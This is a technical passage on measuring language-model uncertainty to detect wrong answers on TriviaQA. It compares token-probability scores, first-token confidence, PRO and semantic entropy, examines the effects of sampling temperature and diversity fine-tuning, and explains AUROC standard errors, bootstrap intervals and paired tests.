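The mean negative log-likelihood rates the correct answer as less certain than the wrong one. The model gave the name a probability close to 1 but spread its probability over several ways of phrasing the sentence, so the nine wording tokens contribute about 95 percent of the total before averaging. The sequence probability ranks the answers the same way, so dividing by length does not cause the error. The wrong answer is rated less certain only when the score uses the name alone, and then by a wide margin. With these probabilities, six wording tokens are enough to make the correct answer look less certain.

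Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured how much this matters on real answers. They had four models answer TriviaQA questions freely, with greedy decoding and no worked examples. They scored each answer twice, once over all its tokens and once over only what they call the exact answer tokens, the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. In a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, for example, these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives the AUROCs for the mean, lowest and highest token probability.

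| Model | Mean, whole answer | Mean, exact tokens | Lowest, whole answer | Lowest, exact tokens | Highest, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Scoring only the answer's tokens, without the surrounding text, made both the mean and the lowest token probability better predictors of errors for every model. The improvement was largest for the two instruction-tuned models, probably because they surround the answer with more text. The means here average the probabilities rather than their logarithms, but surrounding text dilutes either kind of average.

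The highest token probability in an answer is nearly useless for predicting errors, because almost any answer contains a token that the model could hardly get wrong, such as the second half of a long name. It is easy to use this score by mistake in code, by taking the maximum of the token probabilities instead of the maximum of the token uncertainties, which corresponds to the lowest probability. For Llama-3-8B, using the highest probability instead of the lowest would reduce the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.49, so a near-chance result may simply be due to this mistake.

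Orgad and colleagues used two procedures to find the exact answer tokens. When an answer contained the reference answer, they searched for that text. Otherwise they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer, tried up to five times, and dropped the question if every attempt failed. This is a problem because correct answers mostly went through the first procedure and wrong answers through the second, and the first requires the reference answer, which isn't available in real use. If the two procedures tend to select different amounts of text, some of the improvement could come from that difference.

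Models can also extract the short answer from their output without the reference answer. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA answers, each of the four models succeeded on 95 to 99 percent of its own outputs. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports 96.6 percent accuracy when OpenAI's GPT-4o extracts the answer.

### First-token confidence

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, avoid extraction by scoring only the answer's first token. They reason that in a short factual answer, this token often determines which name the model gives. If the probability is spread over several first tokens, the model has not settled on an answer.

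To find the first content-bearing token, their program scans the greedy answer from the start and skips spaces, punctuation and literal prefixes such as "Answer". If nothing remains, it uses the very first token. It then takes the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes

$$\varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. Dividing by $\log 100$ has no effect on the AUROC, so the score ranks answers exactly as the entropy of the first token does.

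Gabriel and Wang tested three instruction-tuned models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA's validation set and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of factual questions. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They prompted the models to answer in as few words as possible, without explanations, and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to grade the answers.

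For comparison, they sampled ten more answers to each question at temperature 0.7 and measured the share that matched the greedy answer, either word for word after minor clean-up or in meaning, as judged by a separate model. They also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Same words | Same meaning | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
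| PopQA, Llama | 27% | 0.632 | 0.866 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| PopQA, Mistral | 25% | 0.701 | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| PopQA, Qwen | 19% | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 64% | 0.614 | 0.769 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 62% | 0.696 | 0.718 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 52% | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.741 | 0.772 |

First-token confidence had a higher AUROC than agreement in meaning in all six cases, averaging 0.820 against 0.793. On TriviaQA the averages were 0.764 and 0.748, and the lead was statistically significant only for Qwen. Gabriel and Wang therefore say only that their score matches agreement in meaning. First-token confidence needs one answer per question instead of eleven, and no second model to compare meanings. Ties may explain part of its small lead, because the share of ten samples that agree can take only eleven values.

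Gabriel and Wang also checked whether the ten samples contain information that the first token lacks. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average, a gain they call marginal. But for Mistral on TriviaQA the gain was 0.045, which is larger than the first token's lead over agreement in meaning for any of the three models on that dataset. The extra samples seem worth generating for that model if the user has the compute.

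The formula doesn't include answer length, but length may still be related to the score. On TriviaQA, longer answers from Llama and Mistral had slightly lower first-token confidence after controlling for correctness, with correlations of −0.18 and −0.17. On PopQA, the correlations were close to zero.

The rule for finding the first token also depends on the format of the answers. It does not skip articles, so for *The Guns of Navarone* the score measures the model's confidence in "The". A model split between that film and *The Bridge on the River Kwai* could still get a high confidence score. First names cause a similar problem, because "John" begins both "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams". And if the model replied "The author was Jack Higgins", the score would have little to do with the name. These cases do not explain why the score does worse on TriviaQA than on PopQA, since agreement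 between samples drops by almost as much.

Gabriel and Wang note that their study is limited to three small open models, English questions and short answers. They fixed the number of tokens at 100 without trying other values. They acknowledge that a Qwen judge may favour the Qwen model, and they did not compare their score with sequence probability or P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true. They don't expect the score to catch errors to which the model gives high probability. They recommend that researchers report the score as a baseline before claiming that repeated samples help.

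### Comparing the most probable answers

A score can also take account of alternative answers as wholes, not just token by token. The method of Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, is called PRO, for "probability only". It uses several answers but looks only at their probabilities. The model produces ten answers by diverse beam search, which looks for probable answers that differ from one another. PRO keeps those whose probability is at least some threshold $\alpha$. If these are $K$ answers with probabilities $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$, the score, in a form equivalent to the paper's, is

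$$\text{PRO} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i \;-\; \Bigl(1-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\Bigr)\log p_K$$

The first term is what the $K$ answers contribute to the entropy over all possible answers. The second covers every other answer the model might have written. If the search has found the most probable answers, none of the others has a probability above $p_K$, so treating each as if its probability were $p_K$ gives a lower bound on the entropy. With $K = 1$, the formula reduces to $-\log p_1$, the negative log-likelihood of the top answer.

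Nguyen and colleagues argue that an uncertainty score does not need to group answers by meaning. Grouping requires extra computation, and one sentence may fit into several groups. The AUROCs they report on TriviaQA include those for semantic entropy, which groups the answers, and semantic density, which measures how similar the answers are in meaning without grouping them.

| Model | Mean log-likelihood | Top answer only | PRO | Semantic entropy | Semantic density |
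|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.789 | 0.806 | 0.819 | 0.668 | 0.799 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.841 | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.624 | 0.684 | 0.802 | 0.682 | 0.862 |
| Falcon-11B | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.592 | 0.706 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.658 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.724 | 0.700 |

PRO did better than semantic entropy for every model but only tied with semantic density, as both averaged 0.78. The results therefore support dropping the groups more than they support ignoring meaning altogether. PRO did better than semantic density on the paper's two other datasets, and across all fifteen combinations of model and dataset it averaged 0.739 against 0.709. The top answer alone scored 0.715.

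The comparison also favoured PRO in some ways. Nguyen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each model and dataset, using about 100 labelled questions, but ran the other methods with the settings recommended in their own papers. On TriviaQA the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.10 to 0.85. For the two Falcon models, the thresholds were so high that PRO gave the same AUROC as the top answer alone. Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage because it is usually estimated from random samples, and the comparison used diverse beam search, which looks for different answers.

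The top answer's total negative log-likelihood also predicted errors better than its per-token mean for four of the five models. This is weaker support than it seems for the case *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* makes against normalising by length, because the experimenters graded answers by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, which tends to reject long answers and so favours scores that penalise length.

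The worked examples in the extended version of *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) count repeated answers more than once. For a question about the sixth president of the United States, Gemma-7B's list contains "John Quincy Adams" three times, each with probability 0.455. Counting all three makes the probabilities add up to more than 1, so the derivation no longer holds. The published PRO score for this correct answer is 0.40, but counting each answer once gives 1.36. For a wrong answer about the cast of the film *Black Mass*, the published score is 2.14 and the corrected one is 2.21. Removing the repeats narrows the gap between the two questions from 1.74 to 0.85, which is smaller than the gap of 1.15 from the top answer alone. If the benchmark runs also counted repeats, some of PRO's advantage may come from agreement between the ten answers and not from their probabilities.

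*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a method that groups tokens of similar meaning with a stripped-down version labelled "probability". On TriviaQA, the stripped-down version scored between 0.86 and 0.89 for six models, and the full method added only 0.01 to 0.02. On Natural Questions, which uses questions from Google, the full method added 0.03 to 0.06. Token probabilities alone thus seem to work nearly as well as the full method on TriviaQA, though grouping by meaning may matter more on other questions.

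### Choosing and reporting a score

An experimenter should score only the answer's tokens, not the whole reply. If a name takes several tokens, the sum of their negative log-likelihoods is the uncertainty of the whole name. The same procedure should extract both correct and wrong answers, without access to the reference answer. It is also worth checking a sample of the extracted answers by hand and reporting how many extractions failed.

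Extracting the name from an answer is much easier if worked examples in the prompt set a short format. Short answers also gave higher AUROCs than full sentences in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*. If an application needs full sentences, the experimenter can still extract the name before scoring it.

A paper should also report several ways of combining the token probabilities for the same answers, such as total and mean negative log-likelihood, lowest token probability and first-token confidence, with the number of tokens as a baseline. The experimenter should choose the main score in advance, because picking the best of five afterwards would make the result look better than it is. The other scores help diagnose problems. If lowest token probability reaches 0.79 and mean negative log-likelihood only 0.64, as for Llama-3-8B, wording is probably diluting the average. If every score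 is near 0.5 even on isolated answers, the experimenter should next check the labels, the direction of the scores and the model itself.

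## Scoring uncertainty from repeated samples

Repeated-sample scores measure how much a model's answers to the same question agree. Some need only the text of the answers, so they work with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. The best-known repeated-sample score is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024.

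### From ten samples to one number

To compute semantic entropy, an experimenter follows four steps.

1. Draw *K* answers to the question at a temperature above zero. *K* is often ten.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Give each group a share of the total, by adding up the probabilities of its answers or by counting them.
4. Take the entropy of the shares.

If group $j$ has the share $q_j$, the score is

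$$\text{SE} = -\sum_j q_j \log q_j$$

Step 2 puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues check this with DeBERTa, a small language model trained to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They put the question in front of each answer, because "Jack Higgins" alone is not a statement and can't entail anything. Their program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and far fewer when most of them agree.

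If a model is asked ten times who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, it might answer Jack Higgins six times, Ken Follett three times and Frederick Forsyth once. Counting the answers gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the corresponding terms of the sum are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23. The semantic entropy is therefore 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Some papers use base 2, which gives 1.30 bits and ranks the questions in the same order. With ten answers, the score ranges from zero nats when they all agree to 2.30 when they all differ.

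Naive entropy skips the grouping. The usual estimate is the average of minus the log probability of each sampled answer:

$$\text{NE} \approx -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(s_k)$$

where $p(s_k)$ is the probability of the $k$-th answer, word for word. Now suppose the model always names Jack Higgins but spreads its probability evenly over ten wordings, such as "Jack Higgins" and "The author was Jack Higgins". Each wording has a probability of 0.1, so the naive entropy is 2.30 nats, as high as if the model were choosing at random between ten authors. The semantic entropy is zero. Length-normalised entropy, which divides each log probability by the number of tokens, has the same weakness.

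### Probabilities or counts

The probability-weighted version of semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the total for all groups. The counting version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, divides the number of answers in each group by *K*. Only the counting version works without access to token probabilities.

The two versions can give very different values for the same samples. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked ten times to name an oil producer that is a close ally of the United States. It answers "Saudi Arabia" five times, and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. The model assigns a probability of 0.58 to "Saudi Arabia" and between 0.02 and 0.12 to each of the other five.

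| Calculation | Semantic entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| Counting | 1.50 |
| Weighted, each different answer included once | 1.24 |
| Weighted, repeated answers included every time | 0.52 |

Vipulanandan and colleagues include the repeats, so Saudi Arabia's 0.58 enters the sum five times and the country gets 89 percent of the total. But a model sampling at temperature 1 already repeats an answer in proportion to its probability. Weighting the repeats by probability uses the same information twice and makes the model look more certain than it is. They also report a naive entropy of 1.95 nats for these samples, but it treats the five identical answers as different. Each country appears in only one wording, so naive and semantic entropy would be equal if the repeats were merged.

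Kuhn and colleagues use another formula in practice. They add up the probabilities in each group, take the negative logarithm of each sum, and average the results, weighting every group equally. They incorrectly call this an unbiased estimate of the entropy. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats, but the formula gives 1.20 whenever both answers appear in the samples. This need not harm the AUROC, but it means a threshold on semantic entropy from one paper may be useless with another paper's code.

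### The original results on TriviaQA

Kuhn and colleagues tested their score on OPT, a family of open models from 2022 without instruction training. The AUROC of 0.83 on 8,000 TriviaQA questions comes from the version with 30 billion parameters, which answered 50.6 percent correctly. The prompt contained ten worked examples, which kept the answers short. For each question, the model produced one answer by beam search, which was graded, and ten more by ordinary sampling, which were used to compute the uncertainty score. The ten samples fell into an average of 1.89 groups when the graded answer was correct and 3.89 when it was wrong.

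Grouping answers by meaning raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.80 for length-normalised naive entropy to 0.83 for semantic entropy on the same questions. Dividing by length made no difference on TriviaQA. A model has few ways to rephrase an answer of one or two words, so different wordings are mostly different answers. For the same reason, the grading rule had little effect on AUROC. Requiring an exact match instead of a ROUGE-L score above 0.3 cut the measured accuracy from 50.6 to 39.4 percent, but the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed at 0.83.

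Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily between runs. They did not expect it to detect errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. Their average AUROC of 0.79 covers five datasets, not just TriviaQA. Both papers tested models that are now several generations old, so their numbers may not hold for current ones. Within the OPT family, AUROC rose with model size.

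### Other measures of agreement

The simplest alternative is to count the groups. This score reached 0.79 in the OPT test, not far behind semantic entropy, but it ignores the sizes of the groups. Ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 get the same score as ten split 8, 1 and 1, although the model favours one answer much more strongly in the second case. The semantic entropy is 0.90 for the first split and 0.64 for the second.

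Lexical similarity is the average word overlap, usually measured with ROUGE-L, over all pairs of samples. Low similarity means high uncertainty, and the calculation needs no entailment model. In the example with three authors, the ten answers make 45 pairs, and 18 of these pairs name the same person. If the model words each author's name the same way every time and the names share no words, the lexical similarity is 18/45, or 0.40. The measure is wrong when different answers share words. "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" were different presidents, but their names have a ROUGE-L of 0.8. It also misses matching answers that are worded differently, such as "Jack Higgins" and "Harry Patterson", two names for the same man that score zero.

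While generating text, a model represents each token by lists of numbers called hidden states. EigenScore measures how widely these hidden states spread across the samples, on the reasoning that answers with different meanings should lie further apart. Computing it requires access to the hidden states, which commercial services rarely provide.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports all three kinds of score on TriviaQA for three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

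| Score | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, counting | 0.745 | 0.778 | 0.732 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.650 | 0.670 | 0.652 |
| EigenScore | 0.758 | 0.641 | 0.640 |

EigenScore did slightly better than semantic entropy on Mistral and much worse on the other two models. Semantic entropy's lead over lexical similarity is less certain than it looks. In *Inv-Entropy*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo at four temperatures and found that lexical similarity had the higher AUROC at each one, by 0.04 to 0.08. Those gaps are within the margin of error, but they don't support the idea that grouping by meaning always helps. The prompt asked only for the name, which again leaves little room for rewording.

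### Sampling temperature

Every score in the table depends on the model's alternative answers appearing in the samples, and a low temperature makes them appear less often. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the first token decides the answer, and the model gives one candidate a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1.

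| Temperature | Probability of the less likely answer | Chance that it appears in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0007 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 12% |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 65% |
| 1.4 | 0.17 | 85% |

At temperature 0.3, the ten samples will almost certainly be identical, so their semantic entropy will be zero whether the most likely answer is right or wrong.

Song and colleagues measured the effect on TriviaQA with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The figures after the ± are standard deviations from resampling the test questions 40 times.

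| Temperature | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.579 ± 0.044 | 0.649 ± 0.055 | 0.695 ± 0.060 |
| 0.7 | 0.679 ± 0.052 | 0.715 ± 0.051 | 0.625 ± 0.058 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 ± 0.062 | 0.775 ± 0.055 | 0.629 ± 0.063 |
| 1.4 | 0.732 ± 0.051 | 0.792 ± 0.051 | 0.578 ± 0.067 |

The AUROC of semantic entropy rose by 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures, and that of lexical similarity rose by almost as much. The confidence the model stated in words, which does not depend on variation between samples, did not improve. This would be expected if low temperatures kept the model's alternative answers from appearing in the samples.

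The size of the rise is uncertain because the test set seems to have been small. Song and colleagues write that they sampled 1,000 questions from each dataset, but that many questions would normally give standard deviations of about 0.02. They also report that semantic entropy was higher at temperature 1.4 than at 0.3 for 25.51 percent of the TriviaQA questions, which matches 25 out of 98, and many of their other percentages are multiples of 1/98. If the test used about 100 questions and the two AUROCs are treated as independent, the rise could be from about 0.02 to 0.28. On a set of science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.548 to 0.773 between the same temperatures, so the rise is less likely to be due to chance.

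At temperature 0.3, semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.579 is less than two standard deviations above chance. Someone who tested only that temperature might conclude that the method does not work on TriviaQA. The main comparison in *Inv-Entropy* uses this figure for semantic entropy. The paper's own score, computed from five answers to each of ten versions of a question, had an AUROC 0.29 higher than semantic entropy's at temperature 0.3 but only 0.08 higher at 1.4.

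The best temperature depends on the model. Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 was best for OPT, because further increases made the samples more varied but less accurate. In Li and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 improved Qwen's score from 0.732 to 0.767 and Mistral's from 0.745 to 0.753, but lowered Llama's from 0.778 to 0.753. At 1.2, with twelve samples instead of nine, all three scored lower than at 1.0. Instruction training may explain the difference from OPT, because it tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, so a higher temperature is needed to sample the others. Experimenters should therefore choose the temperature for each model, using questions outside the test set.

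Other sampling settings can reduce variety in the same way. Kuhn and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with a randomized form of beam search. The beam search samples were about half as diverse, and the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.758 to 0.735.

### Number of samples

With fewer samples, a less likely answer is easier to miss. An answer with a probability of 0.1 has a 41 percent chance of appearing in five samples, 65 percent in ten and 88 percent in twenty. Having few samples also makes the counting version too low on average and limits its maximum, which is 1.61 nats for five samples, however uncertain the model is.

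The counting version also produces ties between questions, since ten samples can split into only 42 combinations of group sizes, a few of which have the same entropy. The weighted version gives finer values when the samples disagree, but it is still zero whenever they all agree.

The benefit of more samples seems to level off early. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to twenty on CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage, and found no significant improvement beyond ten. They then used ten for TriviaQA. On both datasets, semantic entropy gained more from extra samples than length-normalised entropy did, because it counts a reworded answer as a repeat. Going from three samples to ten might improve a result noticeably, at least if the temperature is high enough for the samples to differ, but going from ten to twenty is unlikely to make a near-chance result good.

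### Grouping errors

An entailment model can wrongly split answers that mean the same thing, which makes a correct answer look uncertain. For example, if six samples are "Jack Higgins" and four are "Harry Patterson", the semantic entropy should be zero, but it will be 0.67 nats if the model doesn't recognize Jack Higgins as Patterson's pen name. The model can also wrongly merge answers that differ, such as "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams", which lowers the entropy and hides a real disagreement.

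Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 TriviaQA samples by hand and found that DeBERTa's grouping decisions were right 92.7 percent of the time. On CoQA samples generated at temperature 1.5, it was right in only 61 of 100 decisions, because many samples were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. Length-normalised entropy did better than semantic entropy on CoQA at high temperatures. A very high temperature can therefore weaken semantic entropy by making the grouping worse as well as the answers.

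The same ten samples may also form different groups if their order changes. The method compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, and an imperfect entailment model does not guarantee that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Kuhn and colleagues mention this problem but say they saw no noticeable effect.

Requiring entailment in both directions also splits answers that agree but differ in detail. "He died on 5 May 1821" entails "He died in 1821", but not the reverse, so the two go into separate groups. Li and colleagues give an example from NQ-Open, the set of Google questions. Asked for the name of the border between India and Pakistan, Mistral sometimes gave only the Line of Control and sometimes added that the border is called the International Border outside Kashmir. The graded answer was counted as correct, but the semantic entropy was high. They attribute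 the lower AUROCs on NQ-Open to such cases. This is less of a problem on TriviaQA, where most answers are a single name, although numbers and dates can still cause it.

An experimenter can check the grouping in an afternoon by reading the groups for 100 questions, half with a correct graded answer and half with a wrong one. Splitting equivalent answers in the first half lowers the AUROC, and so does merging different answers in the second. When the answers are bare names, it is also worth computing the score with exact matching after lowercasing the answers and removing punctuation and articles. If that score predicts errors as well as the one based on the entailment model, the entailment model is unnecessary.

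### Training a model to vary its answers

Some models give nearly the same answer every time, even at a normal temperature. In a first trial on SQuAD, a set of questions written from Wikipedia passages, Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave ten identical samples for about 12 percent of its errors. They reasoned that samples from a model trained to respond in more varied ways might also show more of its uncertainty, and they tried two kinds of extra training.

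The first method trains the model on several phrasings of each correct answer. A language model rewrites the known answer to each question in nine ways, and a judge model discards any set whose members do not all mean the same thing. Training uses up to 10,000 examples. The second method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one output over another. The preferred output is a list of varied phrasings of the correct answer, and the rejected output is a list of near-identical phrasings. Neither method teaches the model to give different facts. The hope is that it will keep to one fact when it knows the answer and give different facts when it does not.

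One of their examples shows the intended effect. When asked what colour uniforms the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50 (white), the model answered "Orange" all nine times before training. Afterwards its answers included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white. The model was still wrong, but its answers now varied enough for semantic entropy to detect the error.

In the main test, the model gave one answer at temperature 0.05 for grading and nine at temperature 0.8 for the counting version of semantic entropy. The table shows the AUROC on TriviaQA, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

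| Extra training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.745 (66.3%) | 0.778 (69.3%) | 0.732 (58.8%) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.748 (62.0%) | 0.775 (55.5%) | 0.803 (48.0%) |
| Varied phrasings | 0.770 (62.8%) | 0.807 (60.8%) | 0.805 (51.8%) |
| DPO | 0.761 (69.0%) | 0.816 (69.5%) | 0.807 (58.8%) |
| Varied phrasings, then DPO | 0.772 (61.5%) | 0.810 (61.0%) | 0.839 (52.8%) |

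Every form of diversity training raised the AUROC, by between 0.02 and 0.11. Li and colleagues give no margins of error. All their accuracies are consistent with multiples of 1/400 after rounding, so they probably tested 400 questions, which would put a margin of about ±0.05 on each AUROC. The gains for Mistral and Llama could then be partly or wholly due to chance, though the fact that all nine gains are positive is some evidence that the training helps. The paper also gives two AUROCs, 0.732 and 0.766, for what appears to be the same score on the untrained Qwen model. Using the higher one as the baseline reduces Qwen's largest gain from 0.11 to 0.07.

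Varied phrasings in the training answers explain little of Qwen's improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning without them raised its AUROC from 0.732 to 0.803, and training with them raised it only to 0.805.

Fine-tuning on varied phrasings also made all three models less accurate, by 4 to 9 percentage points, so the AUROCs before and after training are measured on different sets of errors. If training damaged some of a model's knowledge and its samples varied widely on the questions it newly got wrong, the AUROC could rise without the original errors becoming easier to detect. The results for DPO alone are better evidence, because accuracy stayed the same or increased slightly while the AUROC rose by 0.016 for Mistral, 0.038 for Llama and 0.075 for Qwen.

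Raising the temperature also increases variety and takes less compute than training. Li and colleagues repeated the test at temperature 1.0 and compared each untrained model with the best of its trained versions. The trained version was ahead by 0.047 for Llama and 0.029 for Mistral, but by only 0.002 for Qwen, which had gained the most at temperature 0.8. The comparison also favours the trained models because the best version was chosen after seeing the results.

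The most direct test of lost diversity is whether the trained model's semantic entropy can predict which of the original model's answers are wrong. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.637 for Mistral, 0.703 for Llama and 0.744 for Qwen. The original models' own semantic entropy scored 0.745, 0.778 and 0.732 on the same answers, so the trained model was clearly worse for Mistral and Llama and hardly better for Qwen. Li and colleagues take the trained models' scores as a sign that the signal transfers between models. If training had mainly exposed uncertainty already present in the original models, however, the trained models would probably have scored higher, although the comparison is imperfect because training also changed the models' knowledge.

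Less variety among sampled answers probably weakens semantic entropy in instruction-tuned models, but only by a few hundredths of AUROC at ordinary temperatures. The three models scored between 0.73 and 0.78 before any extra training, well above the chance level of 0.5. Semantic entropy would fall close to chance on TriviaQA only if the answers lost much more variety, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did at temperature 0.3, or if there were a fault elsewhere in the evaluation.

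## Checking whether an AUROC differs from chance

An uncertainty score that doesn't predict errors can still get an AUROC of 0.55 by chance, and a bug in the code can lower a good score's AUROC to 0.55. How far the AUROC can vary by chance depends on the number of correct and wrong answers in the test.

### The standard error

Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is roughly how far the measured value would typically lie from the one that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give:

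$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w\,n_c}}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, $n_w$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_c$ is the number of correct ones. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random wrong answers both have higher uncertainty than a random correct one, and $Q_2$ is the chance that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than both of two random correct ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate $Q_1$ by $A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2$ by $2A^2/(1+A)$.

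At chance level, each of three answers is equally likely to have the highest or lowest uncertainty, so $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are both 1/3. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_w+n_c+1}{12\,n_w\,n_c}}$$

With 280 correct and 120 wrong answers, the standard error is 0.032. The 95 percent interval is 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.032, or 0.44 to 0.56, so a useless score would have an AUROC in that range in about 95 of 100 such tests. With 2,800 correct and 1,200 wrong answers, the interval narrows to 0.5 ± 0.02. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

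On the smaller set, the interval for an AUROC of 0.55, computed with $A = 0.55$, runs from 0.49 to 0.61, so the score is compatible with chance but not with 0.75. On the larger set, 0.55 is clearly above chance. Even 0.52 would just pass a significance test there, although it would hardly help anyone find errors.

The approximation for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assumes a particular shape for the distribution of scores, but the result depends little on that shape. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with a method that uses the actual scores, on forty sets of results from a drug-discovery program. The two methods agreed closely, and differed most on the two sets whose rarer class had only 8 and 16 members. Tied scores make the chance-level interval somewhat narrower than the formula gives. If 60 percent of the 400 answers share one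 score, the interval is ±0.055 instead of ±0.062.

The interval covers only the luck of which questions were in the test, not grading errors.

### The bootstrap and paired tests

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty without a formula. Given 400 graded answers, a program draws 400 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the AUROC of the new set, then repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of these AUROCs.

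Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) describe *pROC*, a widely available program. By default, it samples correct and wrong answers separately, which keeps the number of each fixed, and draws 2,000 samples. In their experience, 2,000 samples are enough to determine only the first significant digit of a confidence interval, and 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second.

The program should resample units that are independent of each other. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends resampling whole participants when a study measures each participant several times. In a trivia test with several graded answers per question, the equivalent is to resample whole questions. Treating ten answers to the same question as independent would make the interval too narrow.

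A "±" in a paper may also mean something other than a 95 percent interval. *BEACON* (2026), which combines several signals to detect false answers, gives its main result as 0.8123 ± 0.0102. The 0.0102 is the standard deviation over five random train-test splits. A bootstrap on one of those splits gave an interval from 0.763 to 0.825, or about ±0.03.

Comparing two scores on the same answers calls for a paired test. Suppose one score has an AUROC of 0.79 and another 0.76 on the set of 280 correct and 120 wrong answers. Each AUROC has a standard error of almost 0.03, so their confidence intervals overlap widely. If the two AUROCs were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.039, and a gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. But because both scores are tested on the same questions, a sample that raises one AUROC will usually raise the other. If the two AUROCs have a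 correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only 0.012, and the gap is statistically significant.

Hanley and McNeil's original paper has a table of sample sizes for comparing two AUROCs, but it assumes that each AUROC comes from separate cases. Under that assumption, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 0.70 and 0.75 requires 652 correct and 652 wrong answers per score. Their follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), accounts for the correlation between AUROCs computed on the same cases. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced a version that assumes no particular distribution of scores. A paired bootstrap also accounts for the correlation, by computing both AUROCs and their difference on every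 draw. Robin and colleagues found that it agreed very well with DeLong's test.

DeLong's paired test needs one set of labels for both scores, so it does not suit a comparison between two answering models, which get different questions wrong. The experimenter can instead bootstrap the questions, using the same resampled questions for both models. Testing many scores can also produce false positives, since about one in twenty useless scores will appear to differ from chance at the 5 percent level.

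### Few errors, wide intervals

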